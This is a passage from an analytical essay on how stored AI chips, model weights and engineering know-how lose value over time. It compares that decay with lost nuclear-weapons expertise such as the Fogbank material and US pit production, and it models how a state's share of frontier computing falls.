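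The decision is harder where electric power is scarce, because a newer chip could make better use of the old chip's power. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and rented for about $5.65 an hour in August 2026. Cao and colleagues price it at $75,000, including its share of the server, or $1.71 an hour over five years of constant use. After that cost, the B200 earned $3.94 an hour per kilowatt of chip power. H100s that their owner had already paid for earned about $4.30 an hour per kilowatt, so replacing them with B200s didn't pay.

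At January's rents, the same calculation gives about $2.80 per kilowatt for the H100 and $3.20 for the B200, so replacement was worthwhile then. The margins are thin, and the calculation leaves out installation costs and proceeds from selling the old chips. But it shows how much economic ageing depends on the market, since the same H100 was worth replacing in January but not in August.

### Why old chips can still serve users

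SMM attributes the rise in H100 rental prices mainly to demand for inference, which suits old chips better than training does. In training, one slow chip or connection delays all the other chips. As the leading clusters grow, matching them with old chips would also require far more chips, power and cabling. Inference consists of separate requests, each of which needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, so different groups of chips can serve different users without waiting for each other.

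SiliconANGLE describes the result as a cascade. A chip spends its first two years on training and the next two answering users in real time. It then spends two more on work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk. (SiliconANGLE notes that many of the companies it covers sponsor it.)

Cao and colleagues tested how far down the cascade a chip can go. The V100s they bought have only 16 gigabytes of memory each, too little for Llama-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, so they split the model's layers across many chips. Each chip runs its layers and passes only the result to the next chip, so the slow connections between old chips matter less.

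With a smaller model of 8 billion weights, the cluster's 128 V100s processed about 224,000 pieces of text a second when reading long inputs, 3.6 times as many as a single B200. On ordinary chat traffic, they processed only half as many as the B200. The complete cluster would have cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices.

On the larger model, however, the cluster handled only about 1,500 pieces of text a second, compared with 37,000 for a server with eight B200s. Matching that server would take more than 3,000 V100s. The used equipment would cost roughly $540,000, against the new server's $600,000, and its electricity bill would be about forty times as high. So V100s at $60 each are a bargain for small models but not for one with 70 billion weights, and many frontier models are larger still.

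### Chips in storage

A government that wanted a reserve could buy chips and store them in a warehouse. They would probably keep well, because a chip that is switched off doesn't get hot, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) mentions extreme heat as a possible cause of faster wear. But this is an inference from how chips wear in use, as there seem to be no published failure rates for AI chips after years in storage.

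Storing AI chips does not slow their obsolescence. Cao and colleagues list speeds of 312 trillion calculations a second for an A100 and 2,250 trillion for a B200. If a state had bought A100s in 2020 and sealed them up, each would still work as well as when it was new, but it would have only about 14 per cent of the speed of a B200.

The state would also give up whatever the chips could have earned. An H100 rented out around the clock at nearly $3 an hour brings in about $26,000 a year before costs. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026. At those prices, storing a chip for a year could mean losing more revenue than a used one costs.

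Chips also lose manufacturer support over time. Cao and colleagues note that data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, when their warranties end. A warranty usually starts on delivery, so it could expire before a stored chip is ever used. Once it expires, the owner needs staff who can diagnose and repair faults without the manufacturer's help.

Old chips can also lose software support. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13 of CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to write software for its chips. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to run models efficiently on their V100s. A state that stored the right software with its chips could keep running the models it had at the time, but running a newer model might mean rewriting code written for newer chips.

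### The parts that last longer

Chips are the short-lived part of a data centre. Jean Zay's operators expect its power-supply equipment to last 25 years and its cooling system 20. Fortune (2026) reported that American data-centre leases have traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, but that AI companies now ask for shorter ones because the equipment inside lasts only four to six years.

Li estimates that equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. A state that let its chips age would therefore keep only the remaining third, but this includes the grid connection, and a large new one can take years to get. However, Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so a hall designed for A100s may need rebuilding before it can take their successors.

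Chip factories can also outlast many generations of chips if they are maintained and staffed. But few states have one that can make advanced AI chips, and the manufacturing standard for those chips keeps rising. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the V100 with what it calls a 12-nanometre process and makes the B200 with a much finer one. A factory that still ran the older process perfectly could keep replacing a state's V100s, but it would need new machinery to make B200s.

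## How fast do trained AI models go stale?

A trained model's weights don't wear out as chips do. BLOOM, which a publicly backed research collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The drive will eventually fail, but the owner can copy the weights exactly and check the copy by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with an earlier one. The weights will be the same in thirty years, unlike plutonium-241, which decays into americium whatever its owner does.

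Given the same weights, software and input, a model also produces the same outputs as it did when it was new. (Most services choose each word partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two answers may vary in wording. Neither effect grows with time.)

A stored model goes stale because of changes outside the file. Its knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes, and it falls behind as rivals train better models. If a state only rents the model, the provider may also withdraw it.

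### Knowledge that stops at a date

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data ends. Developers train and test the model after collecting this data, so it is already somewhat out of date when they release it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained an identical model on the same amount of text, but included documents from 2018 and 2019 other than the test documents. They did this with two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts.

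Their measure was perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts each next word. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n words that actually appear, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

On the smaller news collection, the older model had a perplexity of 22.5 and the up-to-date one 21.1, a difference of about 6 per cent. The difference was 8 per cent on the scientific abstracts and 16 per cent on the larger news collection, and it grew as the test text got further from the older model's training cutoff. The 16 per cent probably reflects how the comparison was set up as much as the older model's ageing. More than a third of the up-to-date model's training data for that collection came from the test years, compared with only 6 per cent for the smaller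 news collection.

These averages are modest because most of a language doesn't change in two years. The older model did much worse on names and numbers, and its predictions worsened faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 newly common words, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The model's perplexity on those words was about 110, five times its overall figure. A government would probably ask about these subjects.

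The model had only 287 million weights, about 600 times fewer than BLOOM, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But making a model larger didn't solve the problem. A model with recent data could beat one 60 per cent larger without it.

### How far search and retraining help

The same experiment helps explain why search tools work. The model could copy a word it barely knew if the word was already in the stretch of text it could refer back to. When one of the new words first appeared in an article, the model's perplexity on it was about 695. The second time, perplexity was 76 if the first occurrence was still in that stretch, and above 2,700 if it had dropped out.

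A search tool finds relevant, current pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model draws on them for its answer. A model with a good search tool can therefore name a minister who took office years after its training cutoff.

Search helps less when the model fails to detect that its knowledge is out of date and so doesn't look anything up. It also requires current text. A state that expected to lose foreign search services in a crisis would have to keep its own index of recent documents and update it.

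The other remedy is further training. Lazaridou and colleagues let the old model take a few small training steps on new text as it arrived. This cut perplexity on newly common words from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity only from 22.5 to 22.2. Developers can do the same on a larger scale by continuing to train an existing model on recent data, though adjusting the weights to fit new text can damage older skills. Such training is routine maintenance, but it requires chips, data and people who know how to do it.

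### Seven weeks at the top

Search and updates don't stop a model from losing its place. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, follows the frontier with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

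Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores it has collected. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

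The seven-week figure understates how stable the frontier is, because Epoch AI counts any gain, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's analysis of the leads instead puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and each model's margin of error covers more than ten points. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds data, which can reverse a lead that small. It notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

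The lead has kept changing since June. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Fable 5 on Epoch's index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on that index and then lost it to Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

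How far the frontier has moved matters more to a state with a stored model than who is leading. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, it puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, at about 8 points. At that yearly rate, a model that was the world's best when it was stored would be about 14 points behind after one year and 28 after two.

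When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. If that relationship still held, 14 points would correspond to tasks about seven times as long (2^(14/5)). This estimate is rough because Epoch AI presents the relationship only as an observation from that time.

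### When the provider withdraws the model

A state that uses a model through a company's servers doesn't have the weights, so it loses access when the company retires the model. The table combines release dates from Epoch AI with retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Released | Retired | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | Nearly 13 months |
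| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date, so customers have to test a replacement and switch to it beforehand. Some cloud companies that offer the models, such as Amazon, set their own retirement dates, so customers may be able to keep using a model there for longer.

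Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, so retiring a model doesn't destroy it, and the company hopes to make old models available again at some point. It retires them to free capacity for new models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. The chips that run a one-year-old model may therefore still be useful for years after the company retires it.

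Some models are never available to every customer. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS. A defence ministry that planned to rent such a model in an emergency would need approval from a foreign company, and possibly from that company's government.

A state can avoid these risks by holding the weights itself. It could negotiate for a copy of a company's model, pay for a model of its own, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average in 2026.

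### BLOOM, a model that started behind

BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. French public research bodies granted it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer worth an estimated €3 million. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100s, or roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours. It used 366 billion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, about 3.9 × 10²³ calculations.

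That was only slightly more than the 3.1 × 10²³ that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. BigScience reported in its own paper that the model's English accuracy was roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind several newer models, including OPT, which Meta had released two months before BLOOM.

So BLOOM had no lead in English. Its strength was that it covered 46 languages, including some, such as Swahili and Yoruba, that most developers had neglected. In February 2023, seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta reported that a version of its LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as BLOOM had, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month.

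In late 2022, BigScience released a version of BLOOM that was better at following instructions, but it never trained a larger successor. BLOOM still writes in the neglected languages it covers as well as it did in 2022, though newer models may do so better.

### Falcon 180B, first for two months

Falcon 180B began in a stronger position than BLOOM, with about ten times as much training computation. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released it in September 2023. It has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations by the 6ND rule. Training used up to 4,096 A100s at once, rented from Amazon, for about 7 million GPU-hours in total. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost $14 million.

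On release, Falcon ranked first among open pretrained models on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It scored 68.7, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at 67.4. Hugging Face judged Falcon's overall performance to be somewhere between that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it was still behind the frontier.

Two months later the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which overtook Falcon in the same ranking. Yi has 34 billion weights and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10²³ calculations, less than a sixth of what Falcon took and only about one and a half times what BLOOM took.

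The institute still had a team training models after Falcon 180B, but it stopped competing on size and moved to much smaller ones. The largest in the series it released in May 2025 had 34 billion weights.

Falcon lost its place mainly because developers learned to get more from the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, barely more than Falcon. The estimate may leave out some computing, such as that used to generate training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 147 on the Capabilities Index, above the 143 of o1, which led the world at the start of 2025. A state that stored Falcon's weights in 2023 would have had the same model two years later, but with the computing power used to train Falcon and a team that knew the newer methods, it might have trained something much closer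 to the frontier.

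## Does know-how survive without practice?

Japan's plutonium and Falcon's weights can both sit in storage for years. But the people who know how to use them retire or change jobs, and their written records may not be enough for their successors. Scholars call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning skills, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes its definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy from a paper or a computer file.

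In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that, contrary to a common claim, the world could in a qualified sense uninvent the bomb. If states stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

### Evidence from the bomb programmes

Part of their evidence, which they described in The Independent, is how badly the first bomb-makers underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory, from late 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the longer account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Most of the extra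 work was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but it still took the Soviets four years to build a copy. When Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

Later programmes could read far more published physics, but they weren't faster. The dates here come from MacKenzie.

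| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because every country on the list also had to produce its own fissile material, and some were in less of a hurry than others. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell from such dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

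American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from 50 to 70, so a few dozen retirements could have removed most of that experience.

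### How much could a new team do without?

The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. Some were resisting a complete ban on nuclear tests at the time, and the claim that only tests could train their successors helped their case. The designers had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads. MacKenzie concedes that simpler weapons tolerate more error, so a state that wanted only a crude one might need less experience.

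He gives other reasons for caution. Unlike the first team, a new one would know from the start that the task is possible. It could buy computers and equipment that the pioneers had to invent, and recruit from the nuclear power industry, where engineers learn some of the same skills.

Iraq spent heavily on its nuclear weapons program from the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought advanced equipment from Western companies, but it still had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie thinks a lack of skilled people held it back. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, forcing it onto a harder route to fissile material, so a lack of skill was only one of its problems.

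The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. In 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus" (reported in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*). The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005), who had studied the designers since the 1980s, wrote that the laboratories responded by training newcomers on simulations and laboratory experiments. He also mentioned efforts to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets.

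This training seems to have preserved the ability to look after existing weapons. Nobody knows whether it has preserved the ability to design a new one, because finding out would take a nuclear test. Some people would welcome the loss of that ability. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

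### Fogbank

American warhead production offers a better-documented case of lost knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, and the plant stopped work in the 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed more Fogbank.

By then the agency no longer knew how to make the material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Contractors had dismantled the plant except for a small pilot line.

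The NNSA recognised the danger early. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practise on the pilot line in the meantime. But the plant opened about a year late, and the agency cut the practice short to pay for other programmes. In 2000 it had also considered an easier substitute for Fogbank, but dropped the idea because it was confident that it could repeat what it had done before. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned against that assumption.

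In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. Part of the standby money went to keeping the plant's technicians in practice while they had no warheads to assemble.

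Forgetting the process cost relatively little, since the overrun was less than 3 per cent of the $2.7 billion that the agency estimated in 2006 for the whole W76 programme. GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the plant opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the delay. With a realistic schedule, the NNSA might have relearned the process on time.

But better records might not have saved it. Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained in 2009 that the original makers hadn't known which features of their process mattered. They had been getting a good result without understanding why, so they couldn't have written the reasons down.

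### Thirty-five years without a pit factory

A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead. The United States made its pits at Rocky Flats, near Denver, until federal agents raided the plant over environmental crimes in 1989 and production stopped. Los Alamos made about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, and then production stopped again. Los Alamos completed the first pit of the current programme in October 2024.

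Congress has required the NNSA to be able to make 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030, and the agency has said it will miss the date. In 2020, GAO called for a complete schedule for plutonium work. GAO then identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in likely costs in a 2023 audit, *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate for Pit Production Capability*. The NNSA still hadn't produced the schedule by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

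Pit production costs several hundred times as much to restore as Fogbank did, mainly because the country has to build factories as well as relearn a skill. The NNSA struggles with large construction projects of every kind. GAO found that cost overruns on the NNSA's major projects under construction had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30.

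The government also had little reason to hurry. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises it, concluded that most types of pit would last at least a century. Much of the 35-year gap is therefore due to a lack of need. And the NNSA wants to make dozens of pits a year that it can certify without a nuclear test, under safety rules that Rocky Flats never had to meet. A state rushing to make a few weapons would accept far lower output and standards.

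### Sweden lets its option lapse

The United States at least kept its laboratories open, whereas Sweden built up a latent nuclear capacity and then let it lapse. Sweden's defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and concluded in 1955 that the country could build one if it had the plutonium, according to the historian Thomas Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001). Politicians couldn't agree on whether to build one. From the late 1950s the government officially limited the institute to research on protecting the country from nuclear attack, but it interpreted protection broadly enough to keep the option of building a bomb open. Swedish politicians called this policy "freedom of action".

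Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the institute had ended its weapons-related research by 1972. Forty years later, in 2012, Sweden shipped the United States 3.3 kilograms of separated plutonium left over from its early nuclear research. A scientist who had joined the programme in 1960 at age 25 would have been 77 by then.

Sweden never tried to restart, so nobody knows how much longer a bomb would have taken in 1990 than in 1970. It also kept its nuclear power stations and a defence research institute, from which it could have recruited a new team. But the government had kept its weapons specialists together by giving them related work, and they dispersed once it no longer wanted that work.

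### Is Japan months from a bomb?

Japan has never acknowledged having a weapons team, which makes the short estimates of its breakout time hard to accept. In 1991 the journalist Richard Halloran wrote that Japan was "N minus six months". In 2007 Gary Sick, an American commentator on the Middle East, reported hearing that Japan could build a bomb "over a long weekend".

Yoshihara and Holmes (2009), in *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, rejected these claims. They cited an internal Japanese government report, obtained by the newspaper Sankei Shimbun, which estimated that a serviceable warhead would take three to five years. The work would require several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen ($2 billion to $3 billion at the time). Japan would also need a missile to carry the warhead and a way to show that the warhead worked, and the country is too small and crowded to test one safely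 at home. Yoshihara and Holmes concluded that a credible deterrent would take years, though they considered the commentator Kan Ito's estimate of 15 years too pessimistic.

Some of the disagreement comes from people estimating different things. A single crude device would take the least time and an independent nuclear force by far the most, and the estimates of six months to a year that Albessard reports make most sense for the crude device. The officials' estimate of three to five years is still surprisingly long, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each took that long while also having to produce their fissile material, and Japan already has plutonium. Either the officials were being cautious, or they had in mind a much better warhead than those countries began with. We also know of their report only through a newspaper, so it can't settle how long Japan would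 need.

Any new weapons team in Japan would have to come from civilian industry and universities, where practice is getting harder to find. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) counts seven research reactors and similar experimental facilities, down from a peak of about 20, and only four are running. Kyoto University closed its research reactor in April 2026. Student numbers in nuclear subjects are gradually falling. The industry's workforce has grown slightly, but the commission still worries about passing on expertise. Staff at Rokkasho have waited decades to run a finished plant.

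### What a large training run teaches

AI engineers also learn things on the job that they would struggle to learn elsewhere. Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that its engineers trained on 992 A100s over about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and more than 100 servers taken out of use. The model's prediction error, which should fall steadily, also sometimes shot up, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. They tried other remedies too, including a different training algorithm, which they soon abandoned because progress stalled.

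Some faults appear only at full size. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang et al., 2022) reports that the error jumped on about 20 occasions while Google trained the 540-billion-weight model, but never in the smaller versions trained first. The engineers responded by going back about 100 steps and skipping the next few hundred batches of data. Those batches did no harm when the model trained on them from a different starting point, so bad data alone couldn't explain the jumps. Proper experiments on the full model would have cost too much. Like the makers of Fogbank, the engineers had a method that worked but couldn't fully explain why.

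Later teams have had an easier time. DeepSeek said in its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that training had no unrecoverable jumps in error and never had to return to an earlier copy of the model. Published remedies and more stable model designs have evidently made some of the craft routine. But DeepSeek had trained several models before V3, and the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million excludes the earlier research and trial runs, where a team does much of its learning.

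In April 2025, OpenAI researchers discussed the training of GPT-4.5, which had taken hundreds of people. One researcher thought that five to ten people could now retrain a model of GPT-4's standard. Another said that just knowing someone else has done something makes it far easier, which is MacKenzie's point about the bomb. But the small team would be using OpenAI's current software and experience, which a state that had disbanded its own team would lack.

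### Publication, job moves and new methods

AI researchers publish much more than weapons designers can. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but governments classify the engineering and prosecute people who reveal it. AI developers have published complete models, along with reports on how they trained them. The most advanced companies have become more guarded. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method from its technical report (2023), citing competition and safety. A newcomer can still learn a great deal from the developers of open-weight models, the best of which were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

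Employees often take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Two researchers who had worked on Meta's first LLaMA model helped found the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it released its first model that September. Moves like this are common. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80 per cent of employees at Anthropic stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If those rates held, about 30 per cent of a given group of employees would remain at OpenAI after six years (0.67³), and about 51 per cent at Anthropic.

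A company that is still training models replaces people who leave and teaches the newcomers. A state that had stopped training models would lose those people for good, and probably faster than it would lose weapons designers, who have few other legal employers. The same job market would help the state restart, because it could hire people who had trained a large model the year before, whereas Iraq had no such market. The difficulty would be paying these people enough and persuading them to leave companies with far more chips.

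How quickly methods change matters more than either of these. American weapons scientists still use test data from the 1950s. An AI team that stopped work in 2021 would have missed a basic correction. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a model with 280 billion trained with the same compute. A team that stopped in 2023 would have missed the methods for training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI and DeepSeek made central to their work over the next two years.

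*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the data fitted anything from five to 14 months. At eight months, a team that had perfectly preserved three-year-old methods would need about 23 times as much computing power as an up-to-date team to get the same result (2^(36/8)), and at 14 months it would need about six times as much. The team could catch up on much of this by reading, since many of the improvements are in print, but it would have to practise them before relying on them in an expensive run.

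### Renting the skill

AI systems now write much of the code in the leading laboratories. A state without a practised team might therefore make up for some of the skill it lacks by paying for a model that can write training software, monitor a training run and suggest why the error has jumped. No weapons programme ever had this option. Weapons designers had powerful computers, and by the late 1980s their simulation programs ran to between 100,000 and a million lines of code. But the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they still needed judgement to know when to trust the results.

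That may be less true of AI. A coding model can propose a fix, run a small experiment and interpret the result, all of which a simulation program leaves to its user. It is less useful for faults that appear only in the largest runs, because few people have written about them publicly and each attempted fix is expensive to test. Someone also has to decide whether to stop a run that is costing millions of dollars. A government whose own engineers had never managed such a run would struggle to tell good advice from bad, and engineers who leave most of the work to a model get less of the practice that would teach them to judge it.

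The provider can also end the arrangement. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operate. A state is most likely to want its AI capacity back during an international crisis, when a foreign supplier is also most likely to cut it off. A stored open-weight model that writes code well would remove that risk, but it would cover only the training methods known when it was developed.

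## Does a state that stops lose ability, or only its place?

Suppose a state has as much computing power as the leading AI developer, then stops buying chips but keeps its cluster running and its engineers employed. Its frontier share, r, still falls in proportion to e^(−(g+d)t), where g is the rate at which the leader adds computing power and d is the rate at which the state's chips fail. The share halves every (ln 2)/(g + d) years.

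The 9 per cent a year that news reports quote for chip failures is a pessimistic value for d, since most of those faults don't destroy the chip. The growth rate g has two main candidate values. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. For a state that starts level with the leader, these values give the following results.

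| Leader's growth per year | State's chip losses per year | Share halves in | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 9% | 4.9 months | 18% | 3.3% |
| 5-fold | 1% | 5.1 months | 20% | 3.9% |
| 2.5-fold | 9% | 8.3 months | 37% | 13% |
| 2.5-fold | 1% | 9.0 months | 40% | 16% |

Looking after the chips better hardly helps. Nearly all of the fall comes from g.

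### Which growth rate is right?

The two growth rates differ partly because developers now train models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' own leading clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. Together, these account for growth of about 3.8-fold a year. The remaining growth probably came from spreading training across several sites and using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster.

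A state that has stopped buying chips can still train for longer, so the fivefold figure exaggerates its loss. The 2.5-fold figure may understate it, because a leading company owns more than one cluster. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. The right value of g is probably between the two.

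The American government's Summit supercomputer, for example, led the world in AI performance in 2019, with 27,648 V100 chips. By March 2025, Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Summit's performance relative to the leader had halved about every 13 months for about six years. That is slower than the table predicts, because Summit was unusually large for its time, and a state that starts far ahead of the trend takes longer to fall behind.

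Governments that kept buying supercomputers also fell behind companies. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading public-sector systems grew 1.9-fold a year, but the leading company systems improved faster, so the public systems' relative performance halved about every two years. Pilz and colleagues also describe Japan, Britain and Germany, all once strong in supercomputing, as now playing marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

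Growth at the frontier could slow down. Epoch AI thinks that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. It also expects the top companies' growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's chips. Electricity is another constraint. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured, the leading cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. But even if the leader's computing power doubled only every two years, a stopped state that lost 9 per cent of its chips a year would still lose half its share in about 19 months.

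### The same cluster can do more each year

The share measures only the state's place. To measure its ability, hold the task fixed. Suppose that the state wants to be able to train a model of a certain standard, and that better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of s each year. Its margin, meaning the computing power it has divided by the computing power it needs, is

M(t) = M₀ · e^((ln s − d)t)

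If s = 3, roughly what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, the margin doubles about every eight months and reaches 7.5 times its starting value after two years. If the leader grows fivefold a year, the state's frontier share falls to about 3 per cent over the same two years.

Two OpenAI models provide a rough test of this. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI infers from this comparison that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year. A state that had kept a cluster big enough to train GPT-3 for those five years could have trained a far better model on it in 2025, provided it knew how.

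The margin grows only if the new methods reach the state. If none do, the margin shrinks by 9 per cent a year as chips fail. The state also loses its place faster, because the leader now has better methods as well as more chips. With the leader's computing power growing fivefold and its methods improving threefold each year, the state's effective share halves every three months and falls to about 0.4 per cent after two years.

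### How far behind is 3 per cent?

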